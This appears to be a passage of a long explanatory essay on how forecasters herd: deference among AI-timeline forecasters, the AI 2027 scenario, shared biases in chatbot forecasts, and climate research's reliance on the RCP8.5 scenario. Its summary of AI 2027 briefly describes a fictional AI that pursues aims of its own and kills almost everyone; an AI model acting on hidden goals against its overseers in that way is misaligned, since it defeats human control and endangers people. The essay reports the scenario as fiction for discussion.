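A survey that October was designed to identify the ten. In it, 91 users of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Deferring means adopting another person's judgement on trust, without checking the reasoning.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with biology. Each got at least twice as many mentions as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with about twice as many as anyone lower on the list, so Cotra had at least roughly four times as many as anyone below those four. Giving extra points for first and second choices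 hardly changed the results.

Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three was therefore relying on fewer than three independent opinions.

The respondents were volunteers, so the survey cannot show what share of forum users, let alone AI researchers, deferred to others. It does show that a few names came up repeatedly among those who answered. True deference may have been even more concentrated. Commenters pointed out that people with their own views may have been more eager to respond, and that some of the less popular names probably deferred to the popular ones. Deference is also hard to separate from independent judgment. In the comment thread *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, one reader admitted that even a seemingly personal view owed a great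 deal to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers, and that the reader would have given either forecast less weight on coming across it fresh.

### How AI 2027 became a reference point

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, AI comes close to automating all the programming at the leading American company in early 2027, and China steals the company's model. The AI then speeds up its own improvement, and about a year after automating programming it outdoes the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, the company races on despite signs that the AI has aims of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

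Lifland told AXRP (episode 50, 2026), a podcast about AI safety, that the team wrote the scenario because hardly anyone had worked through a plausible one from start to finish, and a concrete story would give others something to disagree with. The scenario got far more attention than the team expected. US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in an interview, and the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relayed a story from The Guardian.

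Many readers of *AI 2027* remembered mainly the year. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

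The confusion grew in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that reporters had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Some had also mistaken figures based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

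People now measure progress against the scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), written for business readers, checked a year of events against it and cited the team's estimate that AI was advancing at about two thirds of the scenario's pace. By August the team put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. A shared scenario is useful for this, much as a common topic makes the solar analysts' results comparable. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios appeared, given how many people had read this one. He considers slower scenarios plausible, but harder to analyse and less pressing, because people would have time to deal with them later. That is a fair reason to study fast scenarios first, but it doesn't explain why so many people would settle on the same one.

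The scenario also gave a name to an outlook that people already held. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey whose questions follow what it called an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI automates AI research and grows rapidly more capable and dangerous. Most of the 421 respondents came through the social media posts and newsletter of another group, AI Digest. Before the scenario existed, they used figures for late 2024 to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

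| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
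| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group predicted two of the test scores well and two others reasonably well, but the typical respondent expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. A good record on next year's test scores is therefore little help to anyone deciding whose date for AGI to trust.

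### Moving later together, then earlier together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots the forecasts of thirteen named people, FutureSearch and Metaculus, a website that combines many users' predictions. From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasts moved earlier. During 2025, the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus moved later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved earlier.

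Copying would explain these joint moves, but so would shared news. Malcolm Murray, an expert in risk management, told The Guardian that during 2025 many people moved their forecasts to later dates as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. In early 2026 new models handled longer programming tasks than expected, and sales of Anthropic's programming assistant grew very fast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives both as reasons for moving forecasts earlier.

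If forecasters copy one another, followers should move after the person they follow, even when there is no news, and their predicted dates should draw closer together. If they are responding to the same news, they should move at about the same time, whether or not they have seen each other's numbers, and their predicted dates needn't get any closer. The chart can't test the order because FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates. The forecasts also use different definitions of AGI, and Metaculus may include forecasts from the other people plotted.

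Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough dated forecasts to say something about distance.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | 4 years |

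The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts shrank from eleven years to three while they were writing the scenario together, as one would expect from copying. Lifland attributes part of one move, from 2038 to 2035, to spending time around people with shorter timelines. But he was also building a forecasting model in those months, and it gave earlier dates than he expected. After publication, both moved their forecasts later during 2025, Lifland by more. If they had simply been drifting towards each other, Lifland would have moved earlier. The shift therefore favours shared news or shared modelling as the explanation, though both could have been following somebody else with later dates.

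Forecasters who gain new colleagues often gain new evidence too, so even for one person it is hard to tell which changed the forecast. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022. He may have seen evidence there that outsiders couldn't, or picked up his colleagues' views.

The mistaken newspaper stories of January 2026 were almost a test for copying, since they exaggerated a change in an expert's opinion without adding any evidence about AI. People who followed the headlines should have moved their timelines later. The forecasters on the chart moved theirs earlier over the next three months, but they could read Kokotajlo's actual numbers, and the new models came out in the same period. Nobody seems to have checked what happened to ordinary readers' timelines.

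The forecasters' latest joint move followed a November 2026 report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change.

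Forecasters who changed their timelines after reading METR's report seem to have been responding to shared news, but much of the shift was also deference, because they could not see the basis for the report's conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that an Anthropic co-founder conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Cotra, the most popular name in the 2022 survey, now works at METR.

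### Whether to state a view or borrow one

Following a well-informed person often produces a better forecast than working alone. Suppose Ana has studied timelines for years and her estimates are typically off by 5 years, while Ben has spent a weekend on the subject and his are typically off by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives Ana's estimate nine times the weight of Ben's. If Ana estimates 2030 and Ben, working alone, estimates 2040, Ben's best estimate after hearing hers is 2031. Forecasters also have reason to draw on other people because no one person is an expert on chips, software, investment and regulation.

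It is hard to know which forecasters to follow. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world politics, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that whatever they promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

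On that record, people should have listened more to the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that insiders had been saying openly that things were speeding up, so those who were shocked by the METR report had made a mistake earlier. But company leaders gain from optimism, and 18 months is a short record. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's forecast by mid-2027.

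Deferring to other forecasters can help an individual but still harm the group. Someone who has adopted another forecaster's date doesn't know which new results should change it, so they have to wait for that forecaster to revise it. This in itself makes forecasts move together. People who defer are also less likely to come up with new arguments, and may pass on the number without the reasoning. Once all forecasters have adjusted towards one another, nobody can tell how much independent evidence there was, as in a cascade.

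Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are equally well informed and have separately arrived at 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best combined estimate is the average, 2040. But they speak in turn, and each announces the average of their own date and the dates already announced. Ana says 2030, Ben says 2035 and Cara says about 2038, so the average of the announced dates is about 2034. Forecasters can avoid this error by giving two numbers, one from their own analysis and one adjusted for what other people think.

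| | Own analysis | Announced date |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2035 |
| Cara | 2050 | 2038 |
| Average | 2040 | 2034 |

A newcomer who averages the announced dates gets 2034. Ana's analysis gets two thirds of the weight in that average and Cara's only a ninth, because Ben and Cara had already mixed in what they heard. The announced dates span only eight years, while the analyses span twenty, so the newcomer will think the experts agree much more than they do. If all three had given both numbers, the newcomer could have averaged the first column and counted each analysis once.

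The AI Futures Project publishes its model's forecast under each author's assumptions and, separately, each author's forecast "all things considered". Other people's opinions still influence the first forecast. Readers can allow for this in Kokotajlo's case because he explained in the project's August 2026 update that he had assumed AI's boost to programmers was growing more slowly than his own reading of the data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt.

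He was also somewhat reassured that three ways of extrapolating gave nearly the same date. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen assumptions that confirmed their existing views, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. Giving two numbers doesn't solve that problem, or the problem of several people building separate analyses on the same METR graph. Forecasters would also have to list their main sources. Clarke's advice, that people who haven't worked out a timeline should say whose they are using, is easier to follow.

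### Asking the same AI

Forecasters can now borrow views from a chatbot, and they may not think of that as deferring to anyone. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) set out three conditions under which this would damage a crowd's judgement: AI models must make systematic errors, different models must make the same ones, and people must adopt them.

To test the first two, Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. By the standard formula, averaging three such models is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones (Spiro says 1.3). Some of the models may have seen the answers in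 training, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged.

The correlation overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two forecasters answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1 even though neither leaned towards "yes" or "no". Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from a paper published before Metaculus existed. The correlation among human forecasters on the same 568 questions would have been a fairer comparison. The models' shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common bias.

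For the third condition, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts, but they were also moving towards the truth. After adjusting for that, a 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points towards the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are compatible with a shift of up to about 0.7 points.

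This test could easily have missed a real effect. Spiro estimates that it had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The comparison covered only about October 2022 to February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and used models from 2025 in place of those people might have asked at the time. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts were clearly better than the models'. It is an open question whether people who now use much better models every day absorb the models' errors.

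Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models went wrong. Across five subject areas, the two patterns were very similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87), but the similarity disappeared afterwards. With only five areas and 60 later questions, the change could easily be chance. Spiro thinks the models learned human biases from human writing, and so tend to confirm mistakes that people were already making. If that is right, someone who asks three chatbots when AGI will arrive may mostly be hearing the views of Cotra, Kokotajlo and the readers of *AI 2027* again. Spiro suggests a randomised experiment in which only some forecasters get help from AI, to test whether the help pulls their answers towards the models' own.

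## Climate research and the emissions scenarios it relied on

Climate researchers share a few scenarios by design, because committees prepare them for everyone to use, whereas AI forecasters came to rely on the same few people without anyone arranging it. Critics say that RCP8.5, a scenario of ever-growing coal use, came to dominate climate research although it was never likely. Other researchers, counting differently, have concluded that the field neglects high levels of warming.

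### What RCP8.5 assumed

An emissions scenario describes how much carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases people will release each year, usually up to 2100. Researchers make assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy and feed them into a model of the economy and the energy system, which calculates the emissions. Climate models use the resulting levels of gas in the air to project temperature, rainfall and other conditions. Other researchers use those projections to study harvests, floods or deaths from heat.

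Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that detailed climate models need so much computing power that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. Every six or seven years, groups around the world run a small common set. Their results feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

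By 2005 the IPCC wanted new scenarios, but building them from scratch would have delayed the climate modellers. According to *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021), the IPCC instead picked four pathways from the hundreds of scenarios already published, leaving other researchers to work out later what kinds of society could produce them. The pathways were named RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The numbers refer to radiative forcing, the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Forcing was about 2.3 in 2011, and in RCP8.5 it reaches 8.5 by 2100.

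The matching descriptions of society followed about a decade later. SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, describes a rich world whose economy grows quickly by burning fossil fuels.

RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 both require an enormous amount of coal. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), coal use in RCP8.5 rises fivefold by 2100, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. Pielke and Ritchie found that in SSP5-8.5, coal becomes the main source of energy for the world's cars, ahead of oil and electricity.

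Scenarios other than the two extreme ones also assumed heavy coal use. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, examined 200 scenarios from 14 models that assumed no new climate policy. In the middle three fifths of them, coal production in 2100 was between 2.4 and 5 times its 2016 level. They traced this to a 1997 theory called learning by extracting, which holds that companies get better at mining as they mine, so deposits too poor to use today become worth using. Over a century, this would make nearly all the coal in the ground a potential fuel. The modellers knew less about the long-run supply of oil and gas, so when those ran short in a model, coal replaced them.

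Ritchie and Dowlatabadi objected that nobody had tested the theory against data. Recent experience hardly supported it. In an earlier working paper, *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, they had noted that coal prices and consumption had doubled since 1990, which ought to have encouraged plenty of learning. Yet estimates of total reserves fell by two thirds over two decades as knowledge of the deposits improved. Energy forecasters had also badly overestimated future coal use in the past. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely and should no longer be a research priority, though they allowed that modellers might find another route to the same forcing.

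### How a high case became "business as usual"

When the IPCC chose RCP8.5, it was at about the 90th percentile of published "baselines" (scenarios with no new effort to limit climate change). It did not look absurd then because, as Hausfather and colleagues point out, global emissions had just risen by 30 per cent in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars.

Pielke, in *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic*, traces how the lower baselines (scenarios without climate policy) disappeared. At the 2007 workshop that recommended the four scenarios, baselines ranged from about 20 to about 100 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, with RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 roughly at the two ends. The IPCC's report of 2013 and 2014 presented RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as results of climate policy, and its baselines started at about 50 billion tonnes. This left RCP8.5 as the only baseline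 among the four, and its developers had described it as "business as usual". Pielke could not find out why the lower baselines disappeared, and saw no evidence that anyone had removed them on purpose.

Comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 or RCP2.6 was a misleading way to estimate what climate policy would achieve, because the four RCP scenarios came from four different models with different assumptions about population, technology and land use. According to *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026), the scenarios' designers had warned against this comparison, but the US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment made it anyway.

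Defenders dispute how common the mistake was. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a set of replies to Pielke and Ritchie in Issues in Science and Technology, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and a colleague wrote that neither the National Climate Assessment nor recent IPCC reports used the phrase "business as usual". That doesn't contradict Pielke, since a report can use a scenario as its baseline without calling it that. Two other respondents, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, thought the phrase had been accurate for a world with no climate policy but became imprecise once the world began to adopt some.

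Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar for papers that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. They found more than 8,500 from the start of 2020 to mid-June 2021, or about 16 a day. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 used SSP5-8.5. RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of all references to the four RCPs in the 2018 US assessment and nearly 60 per cent in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. It accounted for about a third in the main IPCC report of 2013 and 2014, not far above the quarter that an equal split would give.

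The count doesn't distinguish a paper that treats RCP8.5 as the expected future from one that uses it to test how a model behaves, so it can't show how many researchers misused the scenario. The NASA scientists compared it to measuring honesty by counting how often an article contains the word "integrity". That comparison is too dismissive, because the count does show which scenario the researchers were working with.

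Researchers were slow to respond to the objection about coal. The 2017 paper received only 30 citations in its first three years, according to Pielke (2025) in *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past*. A 2020 commentary in *Nature* by Hausfather and Peters, which recommended keeping RCP8.5 but labelling it an unlikely worst case, has received more than 1,300. Pielke believes climate scientists preferred the gentler message. They may have, but *Nature* also has far more readers than a specialist energy journal, and the 1,300 citations accumulated over more than five years.

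### Coordination and imitation

Much of the clustering of attention on RCP8.5 came from a deliberate decision to share scenarios. The IPCC expected coordination to bring "more homogeneity in the literature", which would make the research easier to assess. Shared assumptions also made the results of different models comparable, as they did for the solar analysts. SSP5-8.5 became the top priority for the next round of modelling partly because researchers could compare the results with a decade of work on RCP8.5. This happened even though such high forcing had been found to arise only under a narrow range of circumstances.

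Climate modellers also had a statistical reason to want an extreme scenario. Simulated weather, like real weather, varies by chance, and a large change is easier to distinguish from that noise. Suppose that chance makes a region's average rainfall differ by about 4 per cent from one model run to the next, and that warming cuts rainfall by 8 per cent under a high scenario and by 4 per cent under one with half the warming. Averaging several runs divides the noise by the square root of their number, so four runs reduce it to 2 per cent, a quarter of the larger change. Measuring the smaller change with the same relative precision means reducing the noise to 1 per cent, which takes sixteen runs and therefore four times as much computing.

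A researcher could use RCP8.5 without believing it would happen. Suppose a crop scientist in 2015 wants to know how maize will fare. She can't run a climate model, so she downloads results from a shared archive. If she picks RCP8.5, she can compare her findings with those of a hundred colleagues, and the effect on maize will be large enough to detect. She might still privately think that the world will never burn so much coal. The scenario's popularity makes it more useful to her, whereas an imitator would pick it because its popularity seems to show that it is a good one, or because it is safer to be wrong in company.

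The two explanations make different predictions about what would lead researchers to stop clustering on the scenario. Evidence that the scenario is implausible should sway imitators who took its popularity as a sign of merit, but not necessarily the crop scientist. A new official set of scenarios should lead her to switch, at least once results from that set are available.

On that test, coordination doesn't explain everything. Climate modellers had finished most of their runs of SSP5-8.5, the replacement for RCP8.5, by about 2020. Yet Pielke reports about 7,500 papers using RCP8.5 between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and he and Ritchie had found almost 7,200 in an earlier period of about the same length. Researchers may have kept using the old scenario out of habit. They may also have wanted to compare their results with older studies, or have had local data prepared only for the older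 scenarios, so the figures don't prove imitation either.

Attention herding is a more likely explanation outside climate modelling. An engineer designing one flood barrier gains little from using the same scenario as a thousand academics, and needs to know what is likely to happen at that site. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who strongly defends using high scenarios in research, accepts in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that banks and consultants have treated such projections as real predictions. He adds that people planning how to adapt to climate change have often assumed that particular scenarios were the most likely. Some of these users may have copied each other, though others probably just trusted the experts and misunderstood what the scenarios were for.

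Pielke also suggests that researchers use RCP8.5 because it gives the most striking results, which appeal to journal editors and reporters. He offers no direct evidence about researchers' motives. But dozens of studies have combined the forcing of RCP8.5 with a different description of society, marked by poverty and rivalry between regions, even though the developers had flagged the combination as implausible. Official coordination and the wish for a strong climate signal don't explain that choice very well, but an interest in the worst imaginable outcome might.

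### The opposite finding

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that IPCC reports dwell on lower temperatures, whereas a focus on high ones might be expected if researchers had flocked to the hottest scenario. The team counted how often each temperature appeared, in the form "3°C", in the main IPCC reports of 2013 and 2014 and the special reports of 2018 and 2019. They then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability.

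The probabilities came from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated how much warming different concentrations of greenhouse gas would cause. Jehn and colleagues used the estimates for 700 parts per million, which many of the scenarios passed by 2100, and for 550 parts per million, roughly the level that governments' stated policies would lead to. The air already held more than 410 parts per million of CO2.

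At 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but accounted for just over 10 per cent of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10 per cent but accounted for less than 1 per cent of them. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

Even these figures may overstate the coverage of high temperatures. The researchers checked the mentions of 5°C to 10°C by hand and found that many had nothing to do with future global warming. The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention referred to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that suits salmon.

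A 2022 follow-up by the same group covered all the IPCC reports published by April of that year. Temperatures above and below 2°C received roughly equal attention in the first four assessments, but only 14 per cent of the temperature mentions in the sixth were above 2°C.

The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the benchmark. One of the special reports, which governments had requested, was about 1.5°C of warming. Jehn and colleagues found that without that report, the mentions roughly matched the probabilities at 550 parts per million. So a single report accounts for much of the gap at the concentration they associated with stated policies. They would reply that this is part of the problem, since nobody commissioned a special report on 3°C.

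More recent projections also change which levels of warming seem neglected. *Plausible 2005-2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C* (Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie, 2022) puts plausible warming by 2100 at 2°C to 3°C. A 2026 estimate puts warming under current policies at 2.9°C, which implies an almost even chance of 3°C or more and about a 3 per cent chance of 4°C or more. If attention should follow these probabilities, the IPCC reports still cover 3°C too little, but 6°C is no longer obviously neglected. Someone who thinks attention should follow probability multiplied by damage could still want far more coverage of 6°C.

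Jehn and colleagues suggested several causes but did not test them. Governments adopted a 2°C limit in 2010 and added the aim of 1.5°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and scientists may have focused on the questions governments were asking. The IPCC works by consensus, which favours cautious statements, and years of accusations of alarmism may have made climate scientists wary of extremes.

### How both counts can be right

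In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and other researchers called the possibility of societal collapse or human extinction from climate change a "dangerously underexplored topic". Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such outcomes deserved study but replied that researchers already gave extreme scenarios a great deal of attention. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up about half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's two most recent reports on impacts.

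The difference between the two groups' findings must come from what they counted, not simply from which reports they read. Burgess and colleagues examined only the reports on impacts, while Jehn and colleagues examined all of them, but Jehn and colleagues noted that the neglect of high temperatures was worse in the impact reports.

For example, suppose a report covers three studies. The first examines maize harvests in the 2090s under RCP8.5. The second examines coral at 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, using data from the years in which an RCP8.5 run passes those temperatures. The third looks at ways to meet the 1.5°C target.

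| Study in the invented report | Mentions of RCP8.5 | Mentions of RCP2.6 | Mentions of 1.5°C or 2°C | Mentions of 3°C or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize in the 2090s | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Coral at 1.5°C and 2°C | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Meeting the 1.5°C target | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Two thirds of scenario mentions refer to the hottest scenario, but only 9 per cent of temperature mentions refer to 3°C or more. The maize study is about a very hot world but seldom gives its temperature. The coral study uses the hottest scenario to examine a fairly mild one, and the policy study repeatedly names the target.

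One of the scientists who replied to Pielke and Ritchie in 2021 was using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the Earth passes successive temperature thresholds, without regarding it as the likely future. Schmidt adds that the IPCC's sixth report described the world at fixed levels of warming, such as 2°C or 4°C, by averaging the models that reached each level. Enough models reached 3°C and 4°C only under SSP5-8.5. So even research on a 3°C world, which many would call the most likely one, depended on the scenario that critics wanted to drop.

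Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, made a different objection to counting scenario names. They wrote that a scenario fixes only emissions, and that the same emissions could lead to a range of temperatures. This is true, but it does little to support their objection for studies of the end of the century. Recent estimates put warming in 2100 under SSP5-8.5 between 3.5°C and 6.2°C, so nearly every study that used this scenario for 2100 would still be about a world at least 3°C warmer.

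Kemp and colleagues' better point was that high warming and catastrophe are different topics. A study of maize under RCP8.5 doesn't show whether a food shortage would start a war. They list five things that could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster in at least one would still be about 5 per cent. The 99 per cent is an illustrative assumption, but the example shows how researchers could run thousands of studies of high warming and still neglect collapse.

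Burgess and colleagues worried that even more emphasis on extremes would crowd out work on more likely futures. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm, as when alarm about overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation. Kemp and colleagues answered that studying a disaster can help people avoid it, citing research on nuclear winter, which helped disarmament movements.

The two sides still agree more than one would expect from their counts. Critics of RCP8.5 want more attention given to the warming that current policies would produce, which is between 2°C and 3°C or slightly more. Jehn and colleagues found that 3°C received less than 3 per cent of mentions. If the reports concentrate on the official targets and an extreme scenario, the future most in need of study may be the one in between. Neither count proves this. Proving it would take a survey that recorded how much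 warming each individual study examined, whatever scenario or temperature the study named.

### The scenarios of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the plan for the next set of scenarios. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also dropped some of the lowest scenarios because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as those scenarios assumed.

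The new CMIP7 set has seven scenarios. None describes a world without climate policy, because such policies already exist. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimated the warming in each scenario by running it through 841 versions of a simple climate model. Full climate models may give somewhat different results.

| Scenario | What happens | Warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 (5–95% range) |
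|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then a fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then a fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Emissions fall fast enough to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
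| Low-to-negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then people remove more greenhouse gas than they emit | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming returns to about 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The new high scenario releases about 3,800 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. It produces 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C to 4.9°C for the highest scenarios of the previous three generations in the same simple model, but temperatures keep rising afterwards. Hausfather gives this scenario about a 60 per cent chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and about a 20 per cent chance of passing 5°C. Even the medium scenario has a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Very high warming remains possible, though it would probably come later and would depend more on how strongly the climate responds.

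Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgement. They count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, but they decline to give probabilities because researchers disagree about the choices that the available methods depend on. For convenience, they also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies in the scenarios. This assumption matters most for the high scenario, in which the damage would be greatest and might slow the growth that drives the emissions.

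### Whether the old scenario was ever plausible

As recently as 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 as realistic as well as useful, arguing that it was the best guide to the climate up to 2050. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had matched the scenario to within 1 per cent, and that it also fitted current and stated policies best up to mid-century.

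Fifteen years of agreement is weak evidence about RCP8.5's later decades, because most of its extra coal use comes then. Schwalm and colleagues' argument is stronger for planning to 2050, if their reading of current policies is right. Pielke and Ritchie thought it was wrong. They compared the scenarios with the International Energy Agency's projections of emissions from energy, which were well below RCP8.5 by 2040. Schwalm and colleagues used total emissions, which also include those from clearing land, so the energy-only comparison is better for estimating how much coal the world will burn.

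When the new scenarios appeared, President Donald Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Schmidt called this kind of reading bad faith, writing that modellers replace their scenarios in every round and had planned this replacement for years. He is right about the schedule, but Van Vuuren and colleagues also called the old high emissions implausible, which a routine update would not have needed to do.

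Pielke thinks the field had become "locked in" to a flawed scenario. He argues that the scenario developers chose levels of forcing first and left the description of society for later, which removed the step at which someone would have asked whether the future made sense. When researchers tried to supply the descriptions, the models behind the other three RCPs could not reach a forcing of 8.5 under any assumptions. By then thousands of papers depended on the scenario. Pielke doesn't think anyone had to act in bad faith for this to happen.

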